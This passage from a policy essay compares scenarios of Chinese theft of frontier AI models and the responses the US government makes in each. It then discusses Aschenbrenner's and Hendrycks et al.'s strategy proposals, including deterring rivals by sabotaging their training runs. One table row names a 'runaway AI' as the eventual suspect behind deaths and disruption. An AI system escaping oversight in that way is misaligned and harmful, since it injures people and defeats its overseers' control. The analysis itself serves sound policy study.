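This scores 1 or 2 on the reorganisation scale, depending on whether placing staff from existing agencies inside a private company counts as a new power. In AI 2027, the stolen model is very valuable, and the theft is discovered immediately and attributed with certainty, yet Washington does not create an agency in response. The public has no part in the decision. The short version adds that the government "separately" wants more control over OpenBrain, so the theft is only one reason for the government's growing involvement.

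AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a variant in which three American companies lead. China's theft again succeeds and is easy to notice. The White House imposes security staff and contract terms on all three companies. They comply and keep racing each other.

| Scenario | Discovery | Attribution | Loss | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
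| *AI 2027* | Immediate | Certain | A model that triples research speed | Security staff placed in the company, cyberattacks on its Chinese rival |
| AI Futures Project | Quick, as the theft is unsubtle | China | The same model, with China over six months behind | Staff and contract terms at three companies |
| Smith and colleagues | Immediate | Unknown for a week, then runaway AI | 26 deaths and wide disruption | Depends on the suspect |
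| Predd and colleagues | Intelligence reports | China | None yet, only the fear of falling behind | Depends on the value of being first |

The theft in AI 2027 is set in a month that has not yet arrived, but some of the scenario's background has held up. Its six-month gap between American and Chinese AI is close to current estimates, and companies are still far from secure against states, as it predicted. In July 2025 its authors pushed back their median forecast for an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading laboratory's best engineer by a year and a half, while still treating 2027 as a serious possibility. A model stolen before AI reaches that level would speed up research less, and a government would have less reason to panic about it.

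Their assumptions about discovery and attribution look more optimistic. Google overlooked Ding's uploads for 19 months, and American agencies still described Beijing's role in distillation as "likely" after studying it in detail. Distillation has also taken over much of the role that theft plays in the story, so the Chinese leadership has less reason to use its one good chance at a theft.

### Two strategy papers

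Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the laboratories' security was far too weak to keep China out, and that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would run some kind of national project to build the most advanced AI. Many others share his view of the laboratories' security. As of early December 2026, the government had not taken over any laboratory, and the accord it signed with the companies in September was voluntary.

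The central proposal of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is "mutually assured AI malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) summarise it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by covertly degrading a training run or physically damaging a data centre, and fear of this would keep every state from trying.

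The proposal depends on a state detecting a rival's bid for dominance, knowing who is behind it and knowing where to strike. A theft could strengthen or weaken deterrence. A country with a copy of the leading model has less reason to destroy the original, so it might leave the American data centres alone. But the victim might see the theft as the start of the rival's own bid for dominance and attack first, as the president in *AI 2027* does. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the RAND critics, argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. The sabotage in *AI 2027* fails for a similar reason, and the White House still has to prevent another theft at home.
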